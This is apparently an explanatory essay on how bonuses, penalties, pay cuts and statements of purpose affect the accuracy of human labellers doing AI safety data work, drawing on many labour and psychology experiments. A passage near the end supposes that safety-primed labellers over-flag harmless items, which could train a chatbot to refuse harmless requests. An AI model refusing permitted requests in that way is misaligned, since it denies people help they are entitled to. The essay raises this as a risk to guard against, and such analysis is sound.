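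Whether a minimum raises the average contribution depends on who is working. If one worker would contribute nothing without a minimum and another would contribute 40, the average is 20. A minimum of 10 raises the first worker's contribution to 10, but if the second takes offence and contributes only 25, the average falls to 17.5. The minimum lowers the average whenever the willing worker cuts back by more than 10. Such cutbacks are more likely to matter in a team where most people were already careful.

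The envelope packers in the experiment by Al-Ubaydli and colleagues apparently did the opposite, making fewer mistakes when they suspected checks. This may be because packers who expected checks had something to lose by being careless, whereas people in Falk and Kosfeld's game could do the minimum without further consequences. Test questions resemble the packers' situation if they cover the whole job. A rule that only sets a minimum, such as 60 seconds per item, is closer to the game, because a worker who resents it can wait out the minute without reading.

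Routine checks may also offend workers less than checks that a boss personally decides to impose. A supplier that tests everybody in the same way isn't singling anyone out. If it starts recording one team's screens after years of not doing so, that team has much more reason to feel distrusted.

### How large is the effect?

In 1994, Cameron and Pierce combined experiments like Deci's in a meta-analysis and concluded that the harm from rewards was minimal and mostly unimportant for education. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), the same researchers called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed.

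The disagreement is partly about how to group the studies. According to Ryan and colleagues, the sceptics copied some numbers wrongly and put some experiments in the wrong category. The categories matter because praise and surprise payments don't seem to do the harm that expected payments do, so averaging them all together can hide that harm. Ryan and colleagues also say that nobody significantly challenged the 1999 results, but Ryan co-wrote the 1999 analysis. The sceptics published a critical comment alongside it, and Cameron, Banko and Pierce produced another meta-analysis in 2001.

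Later pooled estimates are moderate. Rewards for completing a task reduced the time people voluntarily spent on it after the rewards stopped by 0.48 standard deviations, and rewards for performing well reduced it by 0.24. If voluntary time follows a bell curve, the average person who had earned a completion reward spent less time on the task than about 68% of people who had earned none. For performance rewards, the figure is about 59%. A piece rate for labels is a completion reward and an accuracy bonus is a performance reward, so these estimates are another reason to prefer the bonus, although they measure voluntary time rather than accuracy.

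Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) argued in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance* that this debate had distracted researchers from performance itself. They combined 183 samples from schools, workplaces and sport, totalling 212,468 people. People's interest in a task correlated with their performance at 0.21 to 0.45, so differences in interest could account for roughly 4% to 20% of the differences in performance.

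When Cerasoli and colleagues considered interest and incentives together, interest better predicted the quality of work and incentives better predicted its quantity. This matches the concern about piece rates, since the number of labels is a quantity and care is an aspect of quality. Interest also mattered less when an incentive depended directly on performance, as one would expect if incentives crowd it out. But these are mostly comparisons between people, so they don't establish that incentives lower quality. The researchers acknowledge that someone who does a job well may come to enjoy it. Interest could also matter less simply because a strong incentive makes bored people try too.

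In *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: More Smoke Than Fire*, Gerhart and Ledford (2013) doubt that the undermining effect carries over to most jobs, because the evidence for it comes largely from tasks that people enjoyed from the start. Newer research has moved closer to ordinary jobs. A 2025 study by Saini, Uppal and Howard, published in an occupational psychology journal and listed on the Self-Determination Theory website, examines the undermining effect of financial incentives that employees perceive as salient.

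In a meta-analysis of economics laboratory experiments, Irsova and co-authors found that financial incentives improved performance only weakly after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If the benefit is often small, even modest crowding-out of workers' own motivation could cancel it.

### Workers who came for the money

Most data workers were doing the work for pay from the start, so a new bonus can't turn a favour into a market exchange. They may also have little interest in the work for payment to reduce. If a labeller starts with m = 0.12 and loses a sixth of it, as in the first example, m falls to 0.10, which would be hard to detect.

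The experiments with online workers fit this prediction. The 5-cent bonus for Ho and colleagues' proofreaders did no visible harm, whereas the tiny payment in Haifa seems to have done some. Mason and Watts's higher piece rates did not make the work worse. In a rough comparison, Mao and colleagues' planet-hunters who were paid by the minute did about as well as the volunteers, which suggests that payment did not greatly reduce their care.

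None of these studies rules out slower damage to motivation, because they lasted only minutes or hours and none followed the same workers after a bonus ended. Gneezy warns in *When and Why Incentives (Don't) Work to Modify Behavior* that an incentive can work at first and still weaken people's own motivation once it is gone. A supplier that runs an accuracy bonus for one month should therefore keep planting test questions for a few weeks afterwards, to see whether accuracy falls below its level before the bonus.

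It would also be wrong to assume that people who need the money care about nothing else. Ryan and Deci distinguish between people who feel pushed into a dull task and people who accept its purpose as their own. A labeller may dislike reading threats all day but believe that someone should catch them. The puzzle experiments say little about this kind of motivation, because nobody solves a puzzle out of duty. The charity collectors are a better comparison, and the small payment seems to have hurt them. (Whether a developer can create such a sense of purpose by talking about AI safety is a separate question.)

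### Experts and volunteers

Crowding-out is more likely with people who came for reasons other than money. A chemist might agree to spend an evening testing a chatbot because the problem interests her or the risk worries her. If the developer then offers $2 for every dangerous answer she finds, she may compare it with what she earns at work and conclude that the evening isn't worth it. Asking her to volunteer, or paying her something close to her professional rate, would avoid the comparison.

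A fixed fee for the session is probably safer than a small payment per finding. In Deci's follow-up experiments, people who were paid just for taking part kept their interest, and the Haifa students who did well without payment per answer had each received 60 shekels for coming. So an expert can earn a good deal without losing interest, provided the pay isn't per answer. But a fixed fee doesn't reward extra effort, so it relies on choosing people who will work hard anyway.

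Choosing workers who care about the task gets harder as the pay rises. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Why incentives can backfire* (2017) mentions the argument that high salaries for public officials attract the wrong applicants. The same could happen to a red team that begins with 20 enthusiasts and then advertises at $150 an hour. The original members might care as much as ever, while average concern falls because the new recruits came for the money. The developer would see the same drop in m as under crowding-out, but cutting the pay wouldn't necessarily help, since the best-qualified people might be the first to leave. The developer could plant faults to compare the original members' work before and after the change. If their results held up, the problem would be recruitment.

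## Does it matter whether the same pay is called a bonus, a penalty, a gift or a cut?

A supplier that can't afford to pay more can still describe the same pay differently. If labellers get $10 for passing an accuracy check and $8 for failing it, the supplier can call the $2 difference a bonus or a penalty. Early laboratory experiments suggested that people work much harder to avoid a penalty than to earn a bonus, but the effect has been close to zero in most ordinary workplaces and larger online experiments. Wording seems to matter more when pay falls. In one small experiment, online workers were much more willing to accept a pay cut when they were given a decent reason for it. None of this evidence comes from people who judge AI answers.

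### Why a penalty should motivate people more

The usual explanation is loss aversion, which means that losing a sum hurts more than gaining the same sum pleases. de Quidt (2014), in *Your Loss Is My Gain*, uses a model in which people compare a payment, x, with a reference point, r, which is the basic pay named in the offer. The value of the payment to the worker is

x + (x − r) if x is at least r

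x − λ(r − x) if x is below r

The number λ measures how much more a loss counts than a gain. For someone with λ = 2, the two offers look like this:

| | $8 plus a $2 bonus (r = 8) | $10 less a $2 penalty (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the worker passes and gets $10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Value if the worker fails and gets $8 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 8 − 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Difference between passing and failing | 4 | 6 |

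Suppose the worker chooses their probability of passing, e, and reaching it takes 4e² in effort. Their best choice is 50% with the bonus and 75% with the penalty.

The penalty also makes the worker worse off. After subtracting the cost of effort, the bonus contract is worth $9 to the worker and the penalty contract $6.25, so the supplier would have to add $2.75 to the basic pay to make the penalty contract as attractive as the bonus contract. The model therefore predicts that penalties make people work harder but also make them less willing to take the job.

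### Large effects in small experiments

Hannan, Hoffman and Moser (2005) offered business students either $20 plus a $10 bonus for reaching a target, or $30 minus a $10 penalty for missing it. *Bonus versus penalty* (de Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the students chose a higher effort level with the penalty. This was a simulated decision, so the experiment did not measure how much work people did or how well they did it. Hossain and List (2012) also found higher effort with penalties, in a factory where teams made consumer goods for 8 or 16 weeks.

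de Quidt and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect with 853 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had ten minutes to turn words into numbers using a simple code. Some could earn $0.50 plus $1.50 for reaching a target, and others $2 minus $1.50 for missing it. When workers knew that the target was 45 words, they encoded an average of 39 with the bonus and 38 with the penalty. When they knew only that it came from other people's average, the figures were 40 and 41. Neither difference was statistically significant.

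People on a flat $0.50 made much less effort, so these workers did respond to money, but they didn't respond to the wording. The researchers measured loss aversion by offering everyone a series of small gambles, and even the most loss-averse workers worked no harder to avoid the penalty. DellaVigna and Pope also found no clear benefit from penalties in an experiment where Mechanical Turk workers typed for ten minutes.

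Across 26 experiments, penalty wording raised performance by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, which would put the average worker on a penalty contract ahead of about 56% of workers on a bonus contract. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but 0.02 in field experiments, where the margin of error was about 0.05 either way.

The laboratory figure is probably too high. Half of those experiments had 114 participants or fewer. Small samples are more likely to produce striking results by chance, and journals prefer to publish striking results. A standard correction for this bias lowers the laboratory average to 0.02 as well, though the margin of error is wide, at about 0.2.

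Besides changing the wording, some of these experiments paid workers in advance and took back some of the money if they missed the target. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations when workers were paid in advance and 0.08 when they weren't. That difference may be due to chance, but a supplier that changes only the wording of a contract should probably expect the smaller effect.

### Do penalties improve quality?

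Most of the experiments counted output. In the coding task, workers had to encode each word correctly before moving on, so the task couldn't show whether penalties reduce mistakes. Two other experiments came closer to measuring care.

| Experiment | Task | Main measure | Effect of penalty wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannan and colleagues | Simulated business decision | Chosen effort level | More effort |
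| Hossain and List | Factory production | Productivity | Higher productivity |
| de Quidt and colleagues | Turning words into numbers | Output | No clear effect |
| DellaVigna and Pope | Typing | Output | No clear effect |
| Armantier and Boly | Correcting exam papers | Quality | Better performance |
| de Quidt | Copying distorted text | Accuracy | 3.6 points higher |

Armantier and Boly (2015) hired people in Burkina Faso and Canada to correct spelling in exam papers for about three hours. The researchers checked the work afterwards and based bonuses and penalties on its quality. The task is fairly similar to reading a chatbot's answer for errors, and it lasted much longer than most of the online tasks.

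de Quidt asked workers on Mechanical Turk to copy 50 strings of random characters. He then picked one string at random and checked it. A worker might be offered $2 plus $1.50 if the string was right, or $3.50 minus $1.50 if it was wrong. Since every string was equally likely to be picked, a worker who got 70% of them right had a 70% chance of the higher payment.

Workers with the penalty contract copied 3.6 percentage points more of the strings correctly. The penalty seems to have made people more careful, rather than attracting more accurate people. Workers were free to turn the job down, but those who accepted the two contracts had been about equally accurate on a similar task that everyone did for flat pay a few days earlier.

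A supplier could copy this scheme by auditing one label from each batch. It would work best on labels with a clear answer, such as whether a reply breaks a specific rule, and not on preferences, where careful people disagree.

It's also unclear how long any benefit lasts, because most of the experiments observed people for less than two hours. *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing* (Fryer, Levitt and colleagues, 2022) tested performance pay for teachers in two waves. Loss-framed pay improved pupils' maths results by an average of 0.124 standard deviations, but all the benefit came from the first wave. A labeller who sees the same contract every week may similarly stop thinking of the higher figure as money they already have.

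### Who accepts a penalty contract?

De Quidt's experiment contradicted the second prediction, that penalties deter workers. About 42% of workers accepted the bonus contract, and about 52% accepted the penalty contract. The published version, *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2018), covers six experiments. None found that workers avoided penalties, and in four, workers were more likely to accept the penalty contract than the bonus contract.

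The likely reason is that "$3.50 minus $1.50" begins with a bigger number than "$2 plus $1.50". Workers in a follow-up survey thought the penalty contracts were more generous. In two of the six experiments, de Quidt changed which parts of the offer stood out, and the difference in acceptance disappeared.

People who have tried both bonus and penalty contracts seem to prefer bonuses. At Georgia State University, 268 students spent four minutes counting the ones in grids of zeros and ones for 25 cents a grid. In another four-minute round, they received $25 in cash at the start and lost 25 cents for each grid short of 100. When they could choose the contract for a further round, 66% chose the bonus, 22% chose the penalty, and the rest had no preference.

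The penalty raised output by about 3.5 grids among the students who preferred it, and by almost nothing among the others. The students who preferred it had been slower than the others under the bonus, so the penalty only brought them up to the others' level. They may have known that they tended to slack off and wanted something to stop them.

Labellers on a long project are more like these students than like people reading a job offer for the first time. A supplier that advertises "$10 less a $2 penalty" may get more applicants, but some of them may come to dislike the contract. In one factory whose contracts included both bonuses and penalties, workers were more likely to quit after receiving a penalty. (Brownback and Sadoff (2020) found some movement the other way, with workers preferring bonuses but warming to penalties after experiencing them.)

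### Penalties can also encourage cheating

Loss aversion makes passing the check worth more to a worker under a penalty than under a bonus, whether they pass by working carefully or by cheating. In the earlier example, passing was worth 4 with a bonus and 6 with a penalty. If a labeller puts the effort and risk of getting the test answers from a chat group at 5, cheating is worthwhile only with the penalty.

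Car dealers may have reacted in this way. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned 294 dealerships to receive their sales bonuses before or after the sales period. Those paid in advance had to return the money if they missed their targets. The result is imprecise, but it strongly suggests that advance payment did harm. An earlier version of the paper estimated that advance payment reduced sales by 5% and lowered revenue by $45 million over four months. The researchers argue that the risk of losing money gave dealers a stronger reason to game the targets.

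Two smaller experiments show similar signs. Grolleau, Kocher and Sutan (2016) found that people cheated more on a number puzzle when they stood to lose money. Armantier and Boly (2014), in *On the effects of incentive framing on bribery*, offered exam graders money for better marks and found that the graders' willingness to accept the bribes depended on how their pay was described.

Penalties are therefore a poor choice where workers can recognise the test questions or copy a chatbot's answers. A supplier that paid a bonus instead would give up at most a small and uncertain gain in accuracy and avoid adding to the temptation to cheat.

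### Does an unexpected raise buy more care?

A payment can count as a gift if it is more than the worker expected. In the model, a worker who gets $10 values it at 12 if they expected $8, but at 10 if they expected $10. To isolate the effect of the surprise, researchers have to compare an unexpected raise to $10 with $10 offered from the start. Comparing workers who get the raise with workers who stay on $8 mixes the surprise with the extra money.

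The pleasure of the raise should also fade as the worker gets used to $10. If the supplier then goes back to $8, the worker values that at only 4, down from 8 before the raise. A temporary raise could therefore leave labellers unhappier than no raise would.

It is less clear whether people repay a gift with more care. Ho and colleagues found that an extra $1 improved proofreading, but workers may have been more careful because they feared having their work rejected, not because they were grateful. Herbst's typists had no such fear about their fixed payment, and a surprise raise had no clear effect on their output.

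Some people do more than the contract rewards. Of the workers in de Quidt and colleagues' experiment who knew the target was 45 words, about 23% encoded more, although the extra words earned them nothing. The researchers suggest these workers may have been returning the client's generosity, but they may also have enjoyed the task or wanted to protect their reputations.

Higher pay can also improve accuracy when workers know the amount before they accept the job. When de Quidt offered $2 in guaranteed pay instead of $0.50, accuracy rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as much as with the penalty wording. The higher pay also attracted less able workers, so the effect on each person's effort may have been larger than this increase suggests.

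### Pay cuts and the reasons given for them

A cut changes the amount of pay, but an employer can present the same cut in different ways. In *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, Chen and Horton hired Mechanical Turk workers to type out blurred Dutch paragraphs. They paid 10 cents each for the first three paragraphs, then asked most workers to do a fourth for 3 cents. At the usual typing speed, this cut hourly pay from about $3.60 to $1.08. They randomly varied what they told workers about the new rate.

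| What workers were told before the fourth paragraph | Pay | Workers | Share who typed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a cut, since pay stayed the same | 10 cents | 23 | 74% |
| No reason for the cut | 3 cents | 17 | 41% |
| People get faster after three paragraphs | 3 cents | 25 | 68% |
| Some other workers accept this rate | 3 cents | 25 | 64% |
| The client wants to spend as little as possible | 3 cents | 23 | 30% |

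Taken together, the two more reasonable explanations raised acceptance by about 30 percentage points compared with no reason or a selfish one. If workers had cared only about the money, the reason would have made no difference. The groups were small, so the differences between individual explanations are much less certain.

Another 26 workers were simply shown the fourth paragraph, clearly labelled with the new rate and with a button to stop, and all of them typed it. They may not have realised they had a decision to make, or they may have feared losing the money they had already earned. Copying this would be risky for a supplier on a project lasting months, because workers would have time to notice the cut and talk about it.

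The effect on quality was weaker. Overall, workers who accepted the cut made no more errors than workers who kept their old rate. Those who heard the selfish reason made about 50% more errors than those who heard no reason, even after Chen and Horton adjusted for their earlier accuracy. This could be retaliation, but only seven people in each of those two groups typed the paragraph. It was also the only clear difference among five comparisons, and the people who stayed may have differed from those who left.

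Workers in longer jobs can react differently. Chen and Horton describe an experiment by Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, whose vaguely worded job advertisement let them pay some students less than the students expected. Those students produced substantially less. Chen and Horton also cite Mas (2006), who found that New Jersey police forces closed fewer cases for several months after losing a pay arbitration. Lee and Rupp (2007) report that airline pilots were late more often after large pay cuts, but the effect was modest and temporary. Many airlines were close to bankruptcy, which may have made the cuts seem fairer.

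Fully explaining a pay cut may reduce the harm it does. Greenberg (1990) studied two factories that temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose in both, but it rose less where the chief executive spent over an hour explaining the cut and answering questions than where managers explained it briefly. Other differences between the two factories could account for the result.

### Reported pay cuts on AI projects

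Mercor's offer of similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21 resembled Chen and Horton's experiment because it gave a reason for the lower rate, in this case the promise of steadier work. That promise should persuade contractors only if the hours turn out to be available. If they aren't, contractors have been misled as well as paid less, and may react more like the workers in the experiment who were given a selfish explanation for lower pay.

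Contractors might react less strongly to the lower rate if it came with a new project. Chen and Horton cite surveys in which people saw past wages as less relevant after a large enough reorganisation. But contractors who recognise the same work under a new name will probably still compare $16 with $21.

Clients can also cut pay without changing the hourly rate by tightening a strict time limit, as in the case Bianet reported. If a client pays $30 an hour and cuts the allowance from 60 minutes to 40, the most a worker can earn on a task falls from $30 to $20. A worker who still needs an hour to do the task properly could lose the $20 as well. Unlike the typists, such workers can avoid that loss by taking less care.

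Bianet gives no figures on label quality before and after the change, and none appear to be available for the Mercor cut. The experiments make it plausible that some workers in these cases became less careful, but can't show that they did.

### Withheld pay is a penalty too

Many data workers face penalties that aren't called penalties, because platforms withhold pay when a task takes too long or a client rejects the result. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle complaints that included unpaid time waiting for tasks. Surge AI, another supplier, faces claims of wage theft.

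These penalties are often much larger than those in the experiments, and a time limit penalizes slowness instead of mistakes. Suppose a task pays $30 if the worker submits it within an hour. After 55 minutes, the worker wants to check a doubtful fact, but there is a 20% chance that checking it will take them past the deadline. If they already think of the $30 as theirs, the model counts missing out on it as a loss of 30 + 2 × 30 = 90, so a 20% risk counts as 18. If they still think of it as a possible gain, missing out counts as a loss of 60, and the risk counts as 12. A worker who values getting the answer right at 15 would therefore check the fact only if they still thought of the $30 as a possible gain.

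Platforms can encourage workers to think of their pay as already theirs. One freelancer told Bianet that she enjoyed watching her earnings rise in real time on a dashboard. On a project with strict time limits, such a display could make workers more anxious to finish on time and therefore less careful.

Rejecting poor work can give people a reason to be careful, as it apparently did for Ho and colleagues' proofreaders. But labellers can improve only if they know what they did wrong. On the freelancer's project, the team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines. A supplier that withholds pay for a label should at least tell the worker which rule the label broke.

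## Does telling workers that the work makes AI safer make them more careful?

A supplier can change what it tells labellers about the work without changing their pay. It might explain that their labels help stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions, or give the project a code name and explain nothing. In experiments with online workers, telling people that the work had a good purpose made them more likely to take a job and do more of it, and sometimes to accept less money. The evidence on whether it makes them more accurate is mixed. Telling labellers that they are making AI safer could also lead them to call more things harmful, which a developer might mistake for extra care.

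### Tumour cells or "objects of interest"

In the experiment closest to data work, *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and India to click on the centre of every cell in a medical image. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each one after that, down to a minimum of 2 cents, so they had to keep deciding whether to go on.

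Everyone watched a training video first. One group heard that they would be marking cancerous tumour cells for researchers who had too many images to label themselves, and were thanked for their help. A second group learned how to mark "objects of interest" but were not told why. A third group also got no explanation, and learned that their labels would not be kept.

| | Purpose explained | No purpose given | Labels discarded |
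|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Telling workers the purpose of their work clearly increased how much they did, but it had little effect on accuracy. When Chandler and Kapelner counted every image equally, accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points. It rose by 3.9 points among American workers and fell by 3.1 points among Indian workers, but the evidence for the rise is weak and the fall may well be due to chance.

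People who labelled more than ten images were about 14 points less accurate on the later ones, so the extra work could have hidden a gain in care. But adjusting for this and several other differences raised the estimated benefit to only 1.4 points.

Telling workers that their labels would be discarded reduced accuracy by 7.2 points. The true effect may be larger, since more of this group dropped out and the people who left would probably have been the least careful. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that workers had no reason to be accurate if nobody was going to check. Their survey supports this explanation over the idea that pointless work makes people careless, because workers whose labels were discarded rated the task about as meaningful as workers who were given no purpose.

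Telling labellers that their work makes AI safer may do little to make them more careful if they suspect that nobody looks at it. A supplier could show them that somebody does, for example by telling them how the developer used last month's labels or which of their comments changed the instructions.

### Recognition, and a charitable client

Even minimal recognition can keep people working. In *Man's search for meaning*, Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec (2008) paid 104 MIT students to find pairs of the letter s on sheets of random letters, paying less for each successive sheet. Some students wrote their names on their sheets, and the experimenter looked over each sheet and filed it. These students completed an average of 9.0 sheets. Students whose sheets went straight onto a pile completed 6.8, and those who watched the experimenter shred their sheets completed 6.3. The difference between the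 last two groups could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 40 Harvard students built identical Lego figures. They built an average of 10.6 when the finished figures stayed on the desk, and 7.2 when the experimenter took each one apart while they built the next.

Both experiments measured how long people kept going, not how carefully they worked. The letter task made cheating easy, but the researchers found no cheating on the sheets they had kept, whether or not the experimenter had looked at them. There was therefore no visible carelessness that recognition could have reduced.

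The best evidence that purpose improves quality comes from Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues, in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*. They varied both pay and whether the work served a charitable or commercial purpose, and their results suggest that the charitable purpose improved the work.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the tumour experiment, which compared a good purpose with no stated purpose. If people work less carefully for a business than for an unknown client, comparing a charity with a business will make the charity's effect on care look larger. Labelling harmful content for an AI developer is more ambiguous, because the work may both protect the public and earn a large company money.

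### Do paid labellers care what the work is for?

In Burbano's (2016) survey of 434 American Mechanical Turk workers, reported in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, 67% gave money as their main reason for doing such tasks, and about 4% said the tasks were fun. An older survey of 431 workers, *More than fun and money*, found that payment and other external rewards strongly affected how long people spent on the platform, but that enjoyment mattered more for many of them, especially having some freedom in the work and using a range of skills.

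People who need the money still seem to respond to the purpose of the work. Chandler and Kapelner found that the purpose affected participation and output about equally in India and the United States. They had expected a weaker response in India, where earlier research found that 27% of Mechanical Turk workers relied on it as their main income, compared with 14% in the United States.

These workers did general online tasks, so people who choose AI safety work may have different motives. Red-teamers in a 2022 Anthropic study reported a sense of mission, but people who choose to attack a chatbot may feel more involved than people assigned 300 comments to sort.

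### When a good cause leads to worse behaviour

A good cause can also give people an excuse to shirk. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, the economists List and Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and told some of them about the firm's charitable activity. Workers who were told were 24% more likely to shirk their main duties. If 20 in 100 workers would have shirked anyway, about 25 in 100 would do so after being told.

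List and Momeni explain this by moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, knowing that their employer was donating to UNICEF improved the workers' image of themselves, so they felt entitled to behave in ways they would otherwise have considered wrong. The school adds that the donations increased cheating without significantly affecting the quality of the work.

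The wider evidence for moral licensing is shaky. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* used two methods to correct for journals' preference for positive results. One reduced the average effect to about zero, and the other left a small effect of 0.18 standard deviations.

Licensing may also depend on having an audience. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, found stronger licensing when other people were watching and an effect of about zero when nobody was. It suggests that this is why many online studies failed to reproduce the effect. Mechanical Turk workers, who took part in at least one of List and Momeni's experiments, rarely have any contact with the client, so the extra shirking that List and Momeni found may have had a cause other than licensing.

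Licensing also seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. In a meta-analysis covering more than 31,000 people, Ferguson (2024) found that good behaviour reliably led to licensing only in studies that measured whether people then did something bad. This fits the pattern in which people cheat more but don't do worse work. If licensing does affect labellers, a supplier should probably check for padded timesheets and copied chatbot answers before checking the accuracy of honest workers.

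Licensing is probably a greater danger when a supplier advertises its charitable giving than when it explains what the labels are for. A worker who cheated List and Momeni's firm took nothing from the children UNICEF helps, whereas a labeller who clicks through dangerous answers without reading them undermines the safety work itself, and should find it harder to feel virtuous about that work while doing it badly.

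### Does the mission excuse low pay?

Critics object that talk of a mission is a way to underpay people, because workers may accept less money from an employer that seems to do good. Burbano's two experiments give this objection some support. In the first, she told some Mechanical Turk workers about a company's charitable giving, then asked for the lowest payment they would accept for a one-minute image task. They asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents among workers who were not told about the giving, but the evidence for this overall difference was weak.

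The message's effect was stronger for workers with perfect approval ratings. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and with it they gave up about 6 of those 7 cents. A supplier could therefore use such a message to hire its best workers for about the same pay as others.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry jobs at a real start-up. Those who read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on society and the environment bid an average of $73, while the others bid $131. The true effect is probably smaller, because more of the people who saw the message lived in Asia, and the message also said the company provided excellent service and asked applicants to support its goals. Adjusting for location, experience and other differences reduced the gap from $57 to $49, and it was about $33 in an analysis that left out the highest and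 lowest bids.

Accepting lower pay for useful work isn't necessarily exploitation. Chandler and Kapelner cite research showing that scientists give up some salary for jobs with more intellectual freedom. If a labeller knows what the work is for and prefers it to a better-paid but pointless task, the employer would not have helped them by hiding its purpose.

But scientists can usually see what they get in return for the lower salary, and many data workers can't. Data workers also have less to give up. Dias puts average pay for this kind of work in Brazil at under $2 an hour, and reports that none of the companies examined by Fairwork, which rates working conditions on platforms, paid a living wage. At that level, even an 11% discount, as in Burbano's first experiment, is hard to defend, particularly if the developer keeps the savings.

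Using the mission to hold down pay may also destroy the mission's appeal. Nearly half of the workers in Burbano's study who read about the charity took it as a sign that the employer was trustworthy, and those workers tended to accept lower pay. She suggests that people expect a generous company to treat its workers well too. If so, workers may stop believing in the mission once they find that the company doesn't treat them well.

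Burbano measured how much people asked to be paid for their work, but not how carefully they did it. A supplier that introduces a mission statement and cuts pay at the same time won't be able to tell which change affected the labels.

### Can the appeal work if the client is secret?

Dias found that job listings for data work often leave out the client and give the project a nickname. One listing on the Telus platform, "Spoofy Doo", offered Egyptians $50 to record videos that looked like security-camera footage, without identifying the client. Workers often have to sign confidentiality agreements, and Appen's terms bar them from discussing confidential information in outside chat groups.

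A supplier can explain the purpose of the work without naming the client. The message in the tumour experiment described how researchers would use the labels. Similarly, a supplier might tell labellers that their work will train a filter to recognise threats of violence. Most developers could probably allow this without revealing a product plan.

Making the message believable is harder. Dias describes an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism which found that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military. Appen was among the suppliers to the secret unit involved. A worker who has read about that case has good reason to doubt an unnamed client's claim to be making AI safer, and no way to check it. Saying nothing also has an effect, because people guess. One worker in the tumour experiment who wasn't told the purpose assumed that the "objects" were cells, but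 someone who films fake security footage for an unnamed client may imagine something more sinister.

Naming the client would make the claim that the work makes AI safer easier to check, but might make it less inspiring. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told Dias that workers should know whom they work for and how much profit their work generates. A labeller earning $2 an hour might feel proud or angry on learning this. Miceli's argument is about workers' rights, so it doesn't depend on whether the information improves the labels.

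Even an obvious public benefit may not make up for bad working conditions. The Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen dealt with false claims about politics and about floods that had devastated their country, so they could see why the work mattered without being told. But they were rushed and had inadequate guidelines, and Dias found that they often used ChatGPT to classify the posts.

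### A safety message could change the labels

People sometimes change their behaviour when they know an AI system will learn from it. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that tested this with the ultimatum game. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. The researchers told some participants that an AI would learn the game from their decisions.

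Those participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money, according to WashU, the researchers' university. They seem to have been teaching the AI how people should behave rather than showing it how they normally do. A developer who wanted to know which offers people normally accept would get the wrong answer from their choices.

Harm labellers might react similarly to a message about safety. If they believe their job is to protect the public, they may flag a novel's murder scene or a nurse's question about overdoses, just in case. When comparing two answers, they might prefer a polite refusal to a useful reply. A chatbot trained on those labels could learn to refuse harmless requests. This is only a plausible risk, because the ultimatum game differs greatly from harm labelling. But the over-flagging would be easy to miss, because the labellers would also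 catch more of the truly harmful items.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate extra suspicion from extra care. It assumes that each item gives the labeller an impression of how harmful it is, and that the labeller flags every item above some threshold. Harmful items give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The labeller's ability to tell them apart is

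d′ = z(share of harmful items caught) − z(share of safe items wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Lowering the threshold raises both shares and leaves d′ the same. Reading more carefully should raise d′.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 items are harmful, and a supplier introduces a safety message:

| | Harmful items caught | Safe items wrongly flagged | d′ |
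|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 69% (about 14) | 6.7% (about 65) | 2.0 |
| After, if labellers are only more suspicious | 84% (about 17) | 15.9% (about 155) | 2.0 |
| After, if labellers are more careful | 84% (about 17) | 6.7% (about 65) | 2.5 |

If the supplier counted only the harmful items caught, the message would look equally successful in both cases. But the suspicious labellers would have caught three more harmful items while raising about 90 more false alarms. The developer might accept that trade if a missed item could get someone killed. It should then write the lower threshold into the labelling rules so that everyone can apply it consistently, because nobody knows how strongly each labeller will react to the message.

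The supplier could also reword the message, for example by telling labellers that missing a threat can get someone hurt and that flagging a harmless question can deny help to someone who needs it. This gives them a reason to read carefully without suggesting which answer to choose.

The original message may keep affecting workers after the project ends. WashU reports that participants in a study by Treiman and colleagues kept insisting on fairness after learning that their decisions no longer trained an AI. A supplier that moves a team from harm labelling to rating ordinary answers should check for a few weeks whether the team still chooses refusals more often than other raters do.

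## Does a secure job produce more careful work than freelance tasks?

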